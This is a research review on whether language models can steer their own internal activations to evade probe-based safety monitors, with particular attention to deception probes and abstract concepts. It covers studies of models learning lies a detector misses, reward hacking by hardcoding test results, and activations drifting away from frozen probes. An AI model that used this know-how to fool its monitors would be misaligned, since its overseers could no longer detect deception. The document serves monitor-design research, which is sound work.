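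For the component bands, they generated many random directions and kept those that were hardest to predict from simple properties of the text, such as sentence length. They left out the first 19 components, including four that Ji-An and colleagues had used as high-variance targets. The experiment is therefore a better test of readouts that are hard to guess than of the effect of high variance.

Baldelli and colleagues scaled each readout so that scores for the middle 98% of ordinary sentences spanned 100 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, one standard deviation is about 21.5 points. In each session, a model tried to make the score as high or as low as possible. Readouts also drift as a conversation gets longer, so they compared every session with others in which the displayed scores were random.

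In the first experiment, the model could write any sentence of 10 to 20 words on each turn. By the twentieth turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its readouts an average of 24 points in the intended direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its readouts an average of 11. The other three models stayed within one point of zero.

To find out whether access to their own activations had helped, the researchers paired each of the five models as a writer with each as a subject. The writer chose the sentences and saw the scores, but the scores came from the subject's activations. They assumed that the effect would be roughly

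effect = average + skill of the writer + responsiveness of the subject

and estimated these values only from pairs of different models. Suppose that the average effect is 6 points, that a certain model's skill adds 12 when it writes, and that its responsiveness adds 1 when it is the subject. The prediction for that model writing for itself is 19 points. If it achieved 25, the extra 6 would suggest that it had used information about its own activations.

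No model was significantly better at moving its own readouts than the formula predicted. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B were also good at moving other models' readouts, so their success came at least partly from learning which sentences raised or lowered the score. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B did not move any model's readouts, including those of Gemma and Qwen, which suggests that Gemma and Qwen were not greatly changing how they processed the sentences.

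The 24-point average also counts against the idea that a readout is safe if it has no human meaning. Only six of the 42 readouts measure named concepts. Even if those six had each moved 100 points, the other 36 would still have moved about 11 points on average. A model can evidently learn to move a readout that doesn't measure a named concept if it can choose its words and see the results.

This kind of success could help a model evade a monitor, but only if the model could find wording that lowered the score and still served the same deception. Baldelli and colleagues did not test this, since they let their writers produce any sentence without requiring it to mislead a target.

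### When the model cannot choose its words

In their second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues kept the sentence fixed, as Aoki and colleagues had done, and extended the test to ten models and 30 turns. They measured the gap between a model's readouts when it aimed high and when it aimed low. If feedback raised the readout 3 points more than random scores did when the model aimed high, and 2 points more when it aimed low, only the 1-point difference would count as control.

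Three models showed a gap in the right direction. It was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and only 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero, including Qwen3-32B, which had also produced few significant results for Aoki and colleagues. In Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, the effect appeared within a few turns and persisted, and it was about the same whether or not the researchers told the models what the readout measured.

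Each gap combines two opposite shifts, so the average shift in either direction is half the gap. The next table shows how shifts of these sizes would affect a monitor that starts with an AUROC of 0.96 and a recall of 56%, assuming bell-shaped scores and, for the free-writing rows, unchanged behaviour.

| Model and task | Average shift in points | In standard deviations | Recall after an equal fall |
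|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, free writing | 24 | 1.1 | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, free writing | 11 | 0.5 | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fixed sentence | 0.9 | 0.04 | 54% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fixed sentence | 0.55 | 0.03 | 55% |
| Gemma-4-31B, fixed sentence | 0.2 | 0.01 | 56% |

Most of the models' advantage in free writing therefore disappeared when they could not choose their words. The advantage that remained cannot come from the choice of text. This partly answers Aoki and colleagues' doubts, since a few models can change how they process a sentence in response to feedback, even if the change is tiny.

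These averages don't show whether meaningful readouts moved more than meaningless ones. Baldelli and colleagues plot the four families separately, but in the text they don't give figures for each family or say which moved most. They report only that the effect was concentrated in the deeper of the two layers they tested. An average gap of 1.8 points could mean that all 42 readouts moved by 1.8 points, which would give no support to the argument that monitors of abstract concepts are easier to evade. It could also mean that the six concept probes moved by 12.6 points and the rest didn't move, which would strongly support that argument.

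### Safety monitors

Baldelli and colleagues' tests of six safety monitors give some evidence, because all six detect named concepts. Eight models tried to change the monitors' scores on sentences the monitors had flagged, such as a false statement or a deceptive answer. With the sentence fixed, only Qwen3.5-27B shifted the average score across the six monitors in the right direction, with a gap of about one point on a scale from 0 to 100. It did so by raising the score, and no model learned to lower that average.

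If concept readouts were generally easy to move, the gap should have been larger. But this is only rough evidence against the 12.6-point case, because the scales differ and the monitors combined tokens differently from the concept probes in the earlier experiment.

Telling models what a monitor detected did not help them lower its score and often raised it. This may be because naming deception puts the concept into the conversation, and attention can then carry it into the sentence. When models could reason before giving the fixed sentence, no model had a lasting effect in the right direction across the six monitors, although these results were less precise.

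Some effects on individual monitors lasted. Without being told what the monitor detected, Qwen3.5-27B shifted its scores in the right direction for deceptiveness and sentiment and, when it could reason first, for truthfulness. It had no lasting effect on formality, the most concrete of the six targets. These results fit the argument that monitors of abstract concepts are easier to evade, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model and a few of the many combinations tested, and most effects on single monitors changed direction or faded.

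The models may have been able to suppress the concepts even though they failed to lower the scores. The deceptiveness monitors were the least accurate of the six, and if they mostly detected wording, their scores would have stayed high even when the models suppressed the concept.

*Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs*, a post on a separate replication of research on activation control, also reports that models could not evade a deception probe when asked to. It found that even models with a billion parameters or fewer can control their activations to some degree, and suggests that a simple attention mechanism is the reason. All these tests used open models, and Baldelli and colleagues do not rule out stronger control in more capable ones.

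### How much of the case for "easier" survives

A name gives a model one advantage by identifying a target. Gurnee and colleagues could ask Claude to think about citrus fruits, and *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* reports that most of 25 open models could strengthen a concept on command. Nobody can expect a model to know what to do when asked for "principal component 512". Models can therefore plausibly strengthen named concepts more easily than nameless ones when they have no feedback to learn from.

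Evading a monitor usually requires weakening a concept while continuing the behaviour that normally accompanies it. The fixed-sentence experiments provide little evidence that models can do this in response to feedback. They also do not compare named and nameless readouts with the same variance and visibility in the text. Meaning may therefore still make a readout easier to move, but the morality experiment no longer strongly supports that premise.

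There is even less support for the claim that abstract concepts are easier to move than other nameable ones, because none of these experiments compared deception with a concrete feature such as Finnish under matched conditions. The closest comparison is between sentiment, morality and truth, where the most concrete of the three produced the most significant shifts.

This also weakens the advice of Ji-An and colleagues that monitors should use directions that models find hard to control. The advice is sound in principle, but directions with no human meaning are not reliably hard to control, since models moved nameless readouts a long way when they could choose their words. A nameless readout also has to detect the behaviour to be useful. If it does so only because it overlaps with the deception direction, a shift along that direction will move it too. It adds protection only if it responds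 to some other part of the behaviour that the model does not shift at the same time.

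## How control varies with the concept and the layer

The neurofeedback results were hard to interpret because models could guess the target from examples. Researchers can avoid this problem by telling the model which concept to strengthen or weaken. Usually, they tell the model to copy a fixed sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", then measure how strongly its activations represent that word. The copied text is the same under both instructions, so a difference in the activations cannot come from the model's choice of words. These experiments show that control depends heavily on the layer, but they do not establish whether it depends on how abstract the concept is.

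### Noticing a concept and controlling it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can notice a concept in their own activations and whether they can control it. Both tests need a vector for each concept. To get one, Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words.

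In the noticing test, Lindsey added a word's vector to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the word and named the right concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

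Lindsey then compared abstract nouns, concrete nouns, verbs, countries and famous people, with 50 examples of each. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "betrayal", although it had some success in every category.

Opus 4.1's advantage on abstract nouns could come from naming the concept rather than noticing it, because success on the test requires both. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large open models and found that they can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying its content. The models' wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple". This tendency can't explain Opus 4.1's advantage, since lucky guesses would favour concrete nouns.

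The way Lindsey built the vectors may also have made abstract words easier to notice. Most of the 100 comparison words name physical things, such as desks, gondolas and bacon. If 15 of them were abstract, and abstract words scored 1 and physical words 0 along some general direction for abstractness, the average would be 0.15. Subtracting it would leave an abstract word at 0.85 and a concrete word at −0.15, so at the same injection strength the abstract word would get a much larger push along this direction. Emotion is another possible explanation, because Lindsey remarks that the model seemed best at noticing abstract concepts with some emotional content.

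To test control, Lindsey used the copying task and measured the cosine between the activations and the word's vector. All the Claude models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most of them still represented it more strongly than unrelated words when told not to think about it. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had about the same effect as a direct instruction. Sentences that only mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums" and its negative, produced a much smaller difference or none.

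Lindsey averaged these results over a random mix of words, from "denim" and "milk" to "secrecy" and "peace", and did not report control by category. The results on noticing are a poor substitute for that breakdown, because Lindsey expects noticing and control to rely on very different mechanisms. Opus 4 and 4.1 were best at noticing, but older and less capable models typically showed a larger gap between "think" and "don't think". So a model that readily notices "betrayal" may be no better at suppressing it than at suppressing "bread".

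### Representations a model can and cannot put into words

A concept's vector can have parts that respond differently to instructions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors as Lindsey did and split each one into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space is the part of the activations that Claude is ready to put into words.

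They then asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced the representation of its choice with that of another item. The new item was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space part of the representation, but in only 5% when they swapped the remainder. This was even though the remainder holds about 93% of a typical concept vector's variance and they scaled both changes to the same size.

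The contents of the J-space also depend on the task. When Claude had to predict the next word of a story set in the past, the word "past" never appeared there, although Claude's prediction was in the right tense. When Claude was asked to say when the story took place, "past" appeared as it read the same text. Claude therefore used the tense in both tasks but put it into a reportable form only when the task required it.

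Gurnee and colleagues report that instructions of this kind cannot change features outside the J-space, and that these features are mostly low-level, such as syntax and bookkeeping. This is some of the best evidence that monitors of abstract concepts are easier to evade, because instructions would not change what a monitor of a low-level feature reads.

However, the contrast is between concepts Claude can report and background features it uses automatically, not between an abstract concept such as deception and a concrete feature such as Finnish. Concrete features can also be in the J-space, since "Spanish" appeared there even while Claude was only continuing a Spanish passage.

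Control over the J-space is imperfect. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to think about a sum or a member of a category while copying text, or to count the characters in a line while reading. The target almost never appeared in the J-space without an instruction. It appeared often when Claude was told to focus on it, and larger models tended to do better. When Claude was told to ignore the target, it appeared less often but did not disappear. People show a similar "white bear" effect, in which trying not to think of something brings it to mind.

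The wording of the instruction also mattered. "Don't think about" suppressed the concept less than "ignore" did, and just mentioning the concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. Some of a high score under "think about" may therefore come from the word appearing in the prompt, so the score alone isn't evidence of control. The difference between scores under positive and negative instructions is a better measure.

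### A benchmark with concrete concepts

Kowalski and colleagues used the copying task to compare 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They combined 50 neutral sentences with ten concepts. They measured control mainly with d′, a variant of Cohen's d that divides the shift in a concept's average score by the spread of scores without an instruction.

The benchmark has six measures. Dial is a rank correlation, and the others are in units of normal spread.

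| Measure | What it tests | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | Raising the concept | 0.74 | 16.06 |
| Suppress | Pushing it below its no-instruction level | −0.35 | 1.45 |
| Dial | Putting four levels of intensity in the right order | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Temporal control | Raising it in the requested part of the sentence | −0.22 | 6.77 |
| Coverage | Raising it on the type of word where the effect is weakest | −0.54 | 4.03 |
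| Layer targeting | Raising it at one requested layer | −0.035 | 0.054 |

To combine the measures, Kowalski and colleagues converted each one to a number p, where 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control. They then took the geometric mean and rescaled it:

S = 2(p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅p₆)^(1/6) − 1

The scores ranged from 0.059 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B. The top score is better than it looks, because a model with full control on four measures but none on suppression and layer targeting would get only 2 × (0.5 × 0.5)^(1/6) − 1, or about 0.59. Larger models did not generally score higher, and within most families the newer models scored lower.

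Every model could raise a concept to some extent, but most could suppress it only to about the level it had without any instruction. Evasion usually requires more than this. A sentence about a crowded bus has nothing to do with bread, so a model that returns the bread score to normal has only cancelled the effect of the instruction's mention of bread. A deceptive model would have to lower a concept that its own behaviour keeps active, which the benchmark doesn't test.

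A model's ability to raise a concept is also a poor predictor of its ability to suppress it. Gemma 4 31B had the best suppression score, 1.45, but one of the lowest scores for raising, 1.38. Across the 25 models, suppression did not correlate significantly with any other measure.

Whether suppression succeeds can also depend on how researchers measure it. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the activations still pointed more towards the forbidden concept than they did without an instruction. But they were also shorter, so the projection, which the benchmark measures, was close to its normal level. Kowalski and colleagues also found that concepts suppressed on instruction were hard for several kinds of activation monitor to detect.

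The benchmark's ten concepts are denim, lightning, volcanoes, bread, trees, cameras, vegetables, milk, dynasties and deserts. Only "dynasties" is at all abstract, so the benchmark cannot settle whether abstract concepts are easier to control. A model that scores high can control concepts like these but may not be able to control deception, which Kowalski and colleagues suggest may be more distributed.

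In another of their experiments, control did vary from concept to concept. Gemma 3 27B solved algebra problems at five levels of difficulty while thinking about one of 30 concepts. As the problems got harder, control weakened clearly for 13 concepts, strengthened for two and did not clearly change for the other 15. Kowalski and colleagues did not compare abstract and concrete concepts here either.

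Thinking about a concept did not reduce the model's accuracy on the algebra. This is only weak evidence against the argument that monitors of abstract concepts are harder to evade. That argument assumes that changing a concept's representation damages performance on the task, but the algebra did not depend on the instructed concept, and the model was adding the concept rather than removing it. A fairer test would have the model suppress a concept that the task depends on.

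### Why control grows with depth

Experiments with different designs have found weaker control in early layers than in later ones. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An and colleagues found almost no control in early layers when they supplied the sentence, and generally more control in deeper layers. Lindsey found that the gap between "think" and "don't think" typically emerged in the second half of the network. In the benchmark, 19 of the 25 models were best at raising a concept between 85% and 100% of the way through the network.

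The structure of the residual stream helps to explain this pattern. A copied token starts with the same vector whatever the instruction, so the instruction can affect it only through what the layers add. Leaving out rescaling, the shift in the score along a direction v when the vector enters layer ℓ is

Δs(ℓ) = the sum, over all earlier layers k, of v·(Δa(k) + Δm(k))

where Δa(k) and Δm(k) are the changes in what attention and the small network add at layer k. The shift is zero at the start and can grow with each layer. If every layer adds 0.05 along v, the total is 0.2 after four layers and 1.4 after 28.

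Ji-An and colleagues observed this kind of build-up in Llama-3.1-8B. They took the morality direction from one layer and measured the instruction's effect along that direction throughout the network. The effect usually grew up to the layer the direction came from, then levelled off, and fell sharply at the last layer.

The residual stream also helps explain why no model in the benchmark could confine a concept to a chosen layer. What a layer adds stays in the stream, so to represent bread only at layer 20, a model would have to add the concept there and remove it immediately. The highest score for layer targeting was 0.054, on a scale where Kowalski and colleagues counted 5 as full control.

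A model with such coarse control can't lower the score at one late layer without also changing the scores at neighbouring layers. Probes in several late layers may therefore fail together. A probe in an earlier layer is more likely to still detect the concept, if the model already represents it there.

The studies differ on what happens near the end of the network. Lindsey found that the gap shrinks there, and that in Opus 4.1 the word's representation falls back to normal by the final layer. In the benchmark, control often peaks close to the end. The studies tested different models, but their measures may also explain some of the difference, since Lindsey used the cosine and Kowalski and colleagues used the projection. Suppose an instruction adds 2 along a concept's direction, and the length of the rest of the vector grows from 10 to 50. The projection stays at 2, but the cosine falls from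 about 0.20 to 0.04.

### The trade-off for abstract concepts

Kowalski and colleagues suggest placing probes at layers where models have little control. This works only if the concept is already present at those layers, which is more likely for a concrete feature. Information about individual words is available from the first layer, but the model has to compute from it whether a reply is deceptive. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues found that deception probes performed close to chance in early layers.

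Gurnee and colleagues give an example of this delay. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 became the strongest J-space reading about 71% of the way through the network. The next result, 42, followed about 8% further through, and the answer, 49, became strongest only in the final layers. A probe for any of these numbers would have detected little in the first third of the network. More generally, the J-space carried meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through, although they acknowledge that their method may miss earlier content.

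The delay could make monitors of abstract concepts easier to evade even if models control abstract and concrete concepts equally well. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Separation is the distance between the average scores of positive and negative examples, in standard deviations. The scores follow bell curves, and the model lowers the scores for both concepts by the same amount at each depth.

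| Position of probe | Separation for deception | Separation for Finnish | Fall in both scores | Recall for deception at 1% false positives | Recall for Finnish at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 | 3%, unchanged | 95%, falling to 94% |
| Middle | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 75%, falling to 57% | 95%, falling to 88% |
| Late | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 57%, falling to 9% | 95%, falling to 57% |

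A developer can protect the Finnish monitor by placing it in an early layer, where it still catches 94% of cases under pressure. A deception monitor in an early layer is almost useless even when the model isn't trying to evade it, so the best place for it is a middle layer, where it catches 57% of cases under pressure. The deception monitor is weaker because the concept appears in later layers, not because the model controls the concept better. "Abstract" here should mean far from the wording, since a broad concept that is obvious from the text could still be detectable in early layers.

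Moving a deception probe to an earlier layer would also change what it detects. Early layers carry mostly information about words, so the probe would rely more on vocabulary that happens to accompany deception. A model with little control over its early activations could still lower the probe's score by rephrasing its reply. An early-layer probe for Finnish doesn't have this weakness, because a model cannot write in Finnish without using Finnish words.

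The trade-off may be milder in practice than in the table. Control is often strongest near the end of the network, whereas deception probes tend to work best in the middle. A developer may therefore not have to give up much accuracy to avoid the layers the model controls best.

The evidence that control grows with depth also comes largely from raising concepts. In Gemma 3 27B, the model's ability to raise a concept increased sharply in the second half of the network, but when it tried to suppress a concept, the concept stayed near its no-instruction level at every depth. No experiment has measured how far a model can lower a concept at each depth while its behaviour keeps that concept active, so the drops assumed in the table could be too large, especially in late layers.

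## What training does to probes for deception

In the experiments on activation control, the models' weights stayed fixed, and most models could barely lower a score without changing the text. Training changes the weights, so it can alter both what a model writes and the activations that a given text produces. Suppose a model wrote reply A before training and writes reply B afterwards. Let s_old and s_new be a probe's scores on the activations of the original and the retrained model. The change in score then has two parts:

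s_new(B) − s_old(A) = [s_old(B) − s_old(A)] + [s_new(B) − s_old(B)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the new text, and the second measures the effect of the altered activations on that same text. For example, if the score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and reply B would score 0.5 on the original model's activations, then the new text accounts for 0.4 of the fall and the altered activations for 0.3.

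Even the 0.3 drop may not be evasion, because activations also change during training when nobody penalises the model for setting off the probe, which is called drift. To measure the penalty's effect, researchers need a second model trained the same way but without the penalty. If altered activations lower that model's score by 0.25, the penalty explains only the remaining 0.05.

### Drift without a penalty

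In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, froze the probes, and retested them after routine updates to the models. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, did little harm, lowering AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least that much in 43–54% of tests, and in about 14% it left the probe's AUROC below 0.70.

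The information itself usually survived. In a smaller check, new probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A cheaper repair needed no labels. Duan ran the old and new models on the same texts, fitted a matrix A that maps the new activations onto the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result:

s = w·(A h_new) + b

In all 111 cases that needed repair, the repair recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and realignment restored it.

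A probe can keep working after the representation it reads has drifted. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that harmfulness probes still worked after a model had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, even though the representation had rotated. As a toy example, suppose the representations of harmful and harmless texts differ by (1, 0) and the probe reads the first coordinate. If training changes the difference to (1, 1.2), its direction turns by about 50 degrees, but the probe still separates the classes by 1. A change to (0.64, 0.77) turns the direction by the same angle but shrinks the separation by 36%.

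A probe can also keep working after training that makes a model less honest. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. They rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a proof, and at some reward settings the model learned to give that answer to nearly every puzzle. On puzzles with proofs two levels deep, a linear probe fitted before training could still detect whether the goal followed. However, this probe detected the right answer to the puzzle, not an intention to bluff.

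Duan made a rare comparison of monitors with different targets in the same models after the same updates. One of the four monitors detected personal information, a fairly concrete feature, in otherwise matched texts. The others detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and whether an alarming-looking request was really unsafe. The personal-information monitor failed most often, which seems to be evidence against the view that monitors of abstract concepts are more fragile. Duan suggests that narrow features closely tied to a text's wording may lie along low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces.

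But ranking the monitors by starting accuracy gives exactly the same order. If each class's scores follow a bell curve and the two curves have equal spread, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the separation between the two classes' mean scores, in standard deviations. A drop of 0.05 from an AUROC of 0.848 then means the separation shrank by 0.27 standard deviations, while the same drop from 0.993 means it shrank by 1.23. The last column of the table uses this formula to convert Duan's median AUROCs into changes in separation.

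| Target | Median AUROC before | Median change | Tests with a fall of at least 0.05 | Estimated loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 0.46 |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 0.27 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 0.36 |
| Truly unsafe requests | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 0.29 |

The sevenfold difference in the share of large falls shrinks to less than twofold when converted to lost separation. This conversion is rough because the medians may come from different tests. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also taught the models to handle personal information differently, which may have disturbed that monitor in particular. Duan's data therefore provide little evidence that either abstract or concrete targets drift more.

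### When training penalises alarms

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model loses reward for setting off a deception probe. In its coding environment, a model could earn reward by hardcoding the expected test results instead of solving the problem. The paper distinguishes three outcomes: the model may stay honest, it may deceive with activations that no longer set off the probe, or it may deceive in text that the probe gives a low score. Training produced honest models when the penalty and the constraint on how far the model could move from its starting behaviour were both strong enough.

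The activations also shifted away from the probe in training without any penalty, so Taufeeque and colleagues attribute that outcome to drift. On their account, a penalty on the reward encourages the model only to change its text. The mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries replies and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, shows why. If c is the probe's penalty on a reply and π is the probability that the model writes it, the average penalty changes with the weights as follows:

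∇E[c] = E[c ∇log π] + E[∇c]

The first term comes from making some replies more or less likely. The second comes from changing the model's activations while the reply stays the same, which changes the penalty on that reply. Training uses only the first term when developers simply subtract the penalty from the reward, and both when they backpropagate through the probe.

However, the same weights produce both the replies and the activations, so training that targets one can still change the other. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, report that reward penalties alone shifted the activations. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a grading loophole that let it cheat. A probe trained on general examples of this kind of cheating did not prevent it in most runs. The models first wrote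 text that the probe had always been likely to miss. The activations shifted only after cheating was common, lowering the probe's score on the same text by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Drift alone probably doesn't explain this shift. When Wong and colleagues discarded flagged replies from training instead of penalising them, the models still cheated, but their activations did not shift away from the probe. The shift also tended to be larger when the penalty made up more of the reward, although the correlation was weak (magnitude 0.24).

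Narrowing the probe's target did not stop the activations from shifting either. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on examples of the exact form of cheating the loophole allowed. It suppressed the cheating, but in new runs its score on the same text still fell by an average of 0.32. The 95% confidence intervals for this probe and the broader one overlap. The score did not fall this way when the researchers repeated the runs that had supplied the probe's training examples, so a close match between probe and training run mattered more than a narrow target.

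Accuracy before training was a poor guide to success. Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors that made random mistakes. At accuracies of 70% and 90%, these monitors worked as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. The arithmetic of the reward helps explain the difference. A reply earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that runs, and an alarm costs 3. Against a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns an average of

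3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

while an honest attempt, which succeeds about 35% of the time, earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty therefore gets a higher average reward. But if a real monitor catches one version of the cheating only 20% of the time, that version gets an average of 3.5 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.9, and training will favour it. A monitor whose mistakes are random catches every version equally often, so training can't find one that is easier to get away with.

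No training set covers every form of deception, so a monitor for deception is more likely than a monitor for Finnish to miss some cases. Monitors of abstract concepts could therefore be easier to evade even if models have no special ability to suppress those concepts.

### Lie detectors in the labelling of training data

Developers can also use a probe to decide which replies a model should learn from. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this on about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a user's question, a truthful reply, and a deceptive reply that contradicts the background. They trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to simulate human labellers who prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags it. These labellers gave a truthful reply 1 point, an undetected lie 2, and a detected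 lie −1.

If the detector catches a share t of all lies, the average lie is worth

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever the detection rate t is above one third, so a model that lied without regard to the detector would score worse than an honest one.

The outcome depended on the training method. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each prompt, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. When the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies, models trained this way lied in more than 85% of their replies. At most of these detection rates, the average lie would not have raised the reward, so the models had evidently learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector missed. With DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of replies and gives the model no chance to experiment, deception stayed below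 25% at realistic detection rates.

The restraint on how far a model could move also mattered. GRPO maximises

J = R − β D

where R is the reward, D measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the strength of the restraint. The table gives some of the results.

| Method | Lies caught by the detector used in labelling | Restraint | Result |
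|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | Default | 8% of replies were lies |
| GRPO | 57% | Default | 93% were lies |
| GRPO | About 70% | Weak (β below 0.05) | About 90% were undetected lies |
| GRPO | About 70% | Strong | Lies became rare |
| DPO | 82% | Default | 15% were lies |

The restraint made much less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies. The restraint may also have worked well because the starting model had already learned to be honest. Cundy and Gleave recommend detection rates above 90%, training methods that explore little, and an extra monitor that is not used in training.

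Many of the undetected lies from the model in the second row still scored well above typical truthful replies. A lower alarm threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave calculated the detector's scores from the original model's activations throughout, so only the first bracket in the equation at the start of this section could change. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to write lies that a detector misses, but it does not test whether the model can hide its own representation of deception. It therefore supports the view that coverage matters but leaves open whether models can weaken an abstract concept more easily than a concrete one.

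### Old probes and new probes

Other experiments let training change the activations directly through the probe's score. Libon and colleagues did this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), using models that readily answered harmful requests. When they froze the harmfulness probe, the probe's penalty fell to zero, but the models remained substantially harmful. When they kept updating the probe during training, harmful answers became much rarer, though many of the replacements were garbled or missed the point of the request.

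Libon and colleagues also trained a reasoning model against updated dishonesty probes. Its honesty score on questions that pressured it to lie rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and its answers stayed coherent. New linear probes fitted after training had an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 before training) and 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness (0.88–0.89 before). The new probes could still detect both concepts, so the frozen harmfulness probe had failed because it no longer fit the model.

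*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared penalties that act directly on the activations with penalties that only reduce the reward. One test involved harmful answers, and another involved an AI agent that had to reach a target number by arithmetic but could look it up in a forbidden file. The figures are AUROC for harmfulness and balanced accuracy for the forbidden file.

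| Target | How the penalty acted | Original probe before | Original probe after | New linear probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Directly on activations | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmful answers | Through the reward only | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | Not needed |
| Use of forbidden file | Directly on activations | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Use of forbidden file | Through the reward only | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

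The probe for the use of a particular file failed at least as badly as the harmfulness probe when models were trained directly against them, even though file use is a more concrete target. The models, tasks and penalties differed, so this doesn't show that concrete targets are more fragile. Longer training also made the problem worse. After 400 updates, the original harmfulness probe on one model had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, while newly trained probes scored 0.83–0.87.

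These results seem to conflict with those of Wong and colleagues, who saw activations shift under reward penalties alone. The choice of text may partly explain the difference. For the forbidden file, Fel and colleagues tested the probes on replies the original model had written, whereas Wong and colleagues used the replies each model was writing at that point in its training. A model's activations may change most on the kinds of reply training has reinforced.

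A simplified model by Fel and colleagues shows why the information can survive after a probe stops working. They block the direction that carries a concept and let training continue. If the concept still helps with the task, the model starts to represent it along other directions that its later layers already read. Just after the block, the new signal grows at a rate of about

‖Pw‖ × β

β is how much the concept contributes to the best prediction (not the KL penalty weight in GRPO), and ‖Pw‖ is how strongly the later layers respond to the unblocked directions. A concept returns quickly if it is useful for the prediction and not at all if it contributes nothing.

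The argument that monitors of abstract concepts are harder to evade because the model needs the concept applies better to future monitors than to the current one. If deception depends on a representation of the truth, training will tend to preserve that information, and a developer with suitable labels can fit a new probe to it. But the model does not need to keep the information where the old probe reads it.

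The same mechanism also affects concrete features. Fel and colleagues trained an image model on photographs of birds and penalised it for relying on whether the background was land or water. When the penalty acted on a fixed direction, training shifted the information about the background to another direction. They also tried to remove every linear trace of the background at one middle layer during training. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. Under some penalties at the last layer, even a new nonlinear probe failed, so refitting a probe is not always enough. Fel and colleagues' results for language models were mostly favourable, but they leave open whether those results will hold for the largest models.

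### The missing matched comparison

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found, in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, that adversaries can defeat harmfulness probes, though doing so reduces performance on a complex task. Probes for abstract concepts can therefore be evaded, but the drop in performance fits the claim that hiding a concept can disrupt work that depends on it.

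In *Neural Chameleons*, McGuinness and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to hide concrete concepts from probes also hid deception and harmfulness. This counts against the idea that abstract concepts are protected because they are spread out. Since the models learned to hide concrete concepts too, the result favours the view that abstraction is not what determines how easily a probe is evaded, but it does not show which kind of concept is easier to hide.

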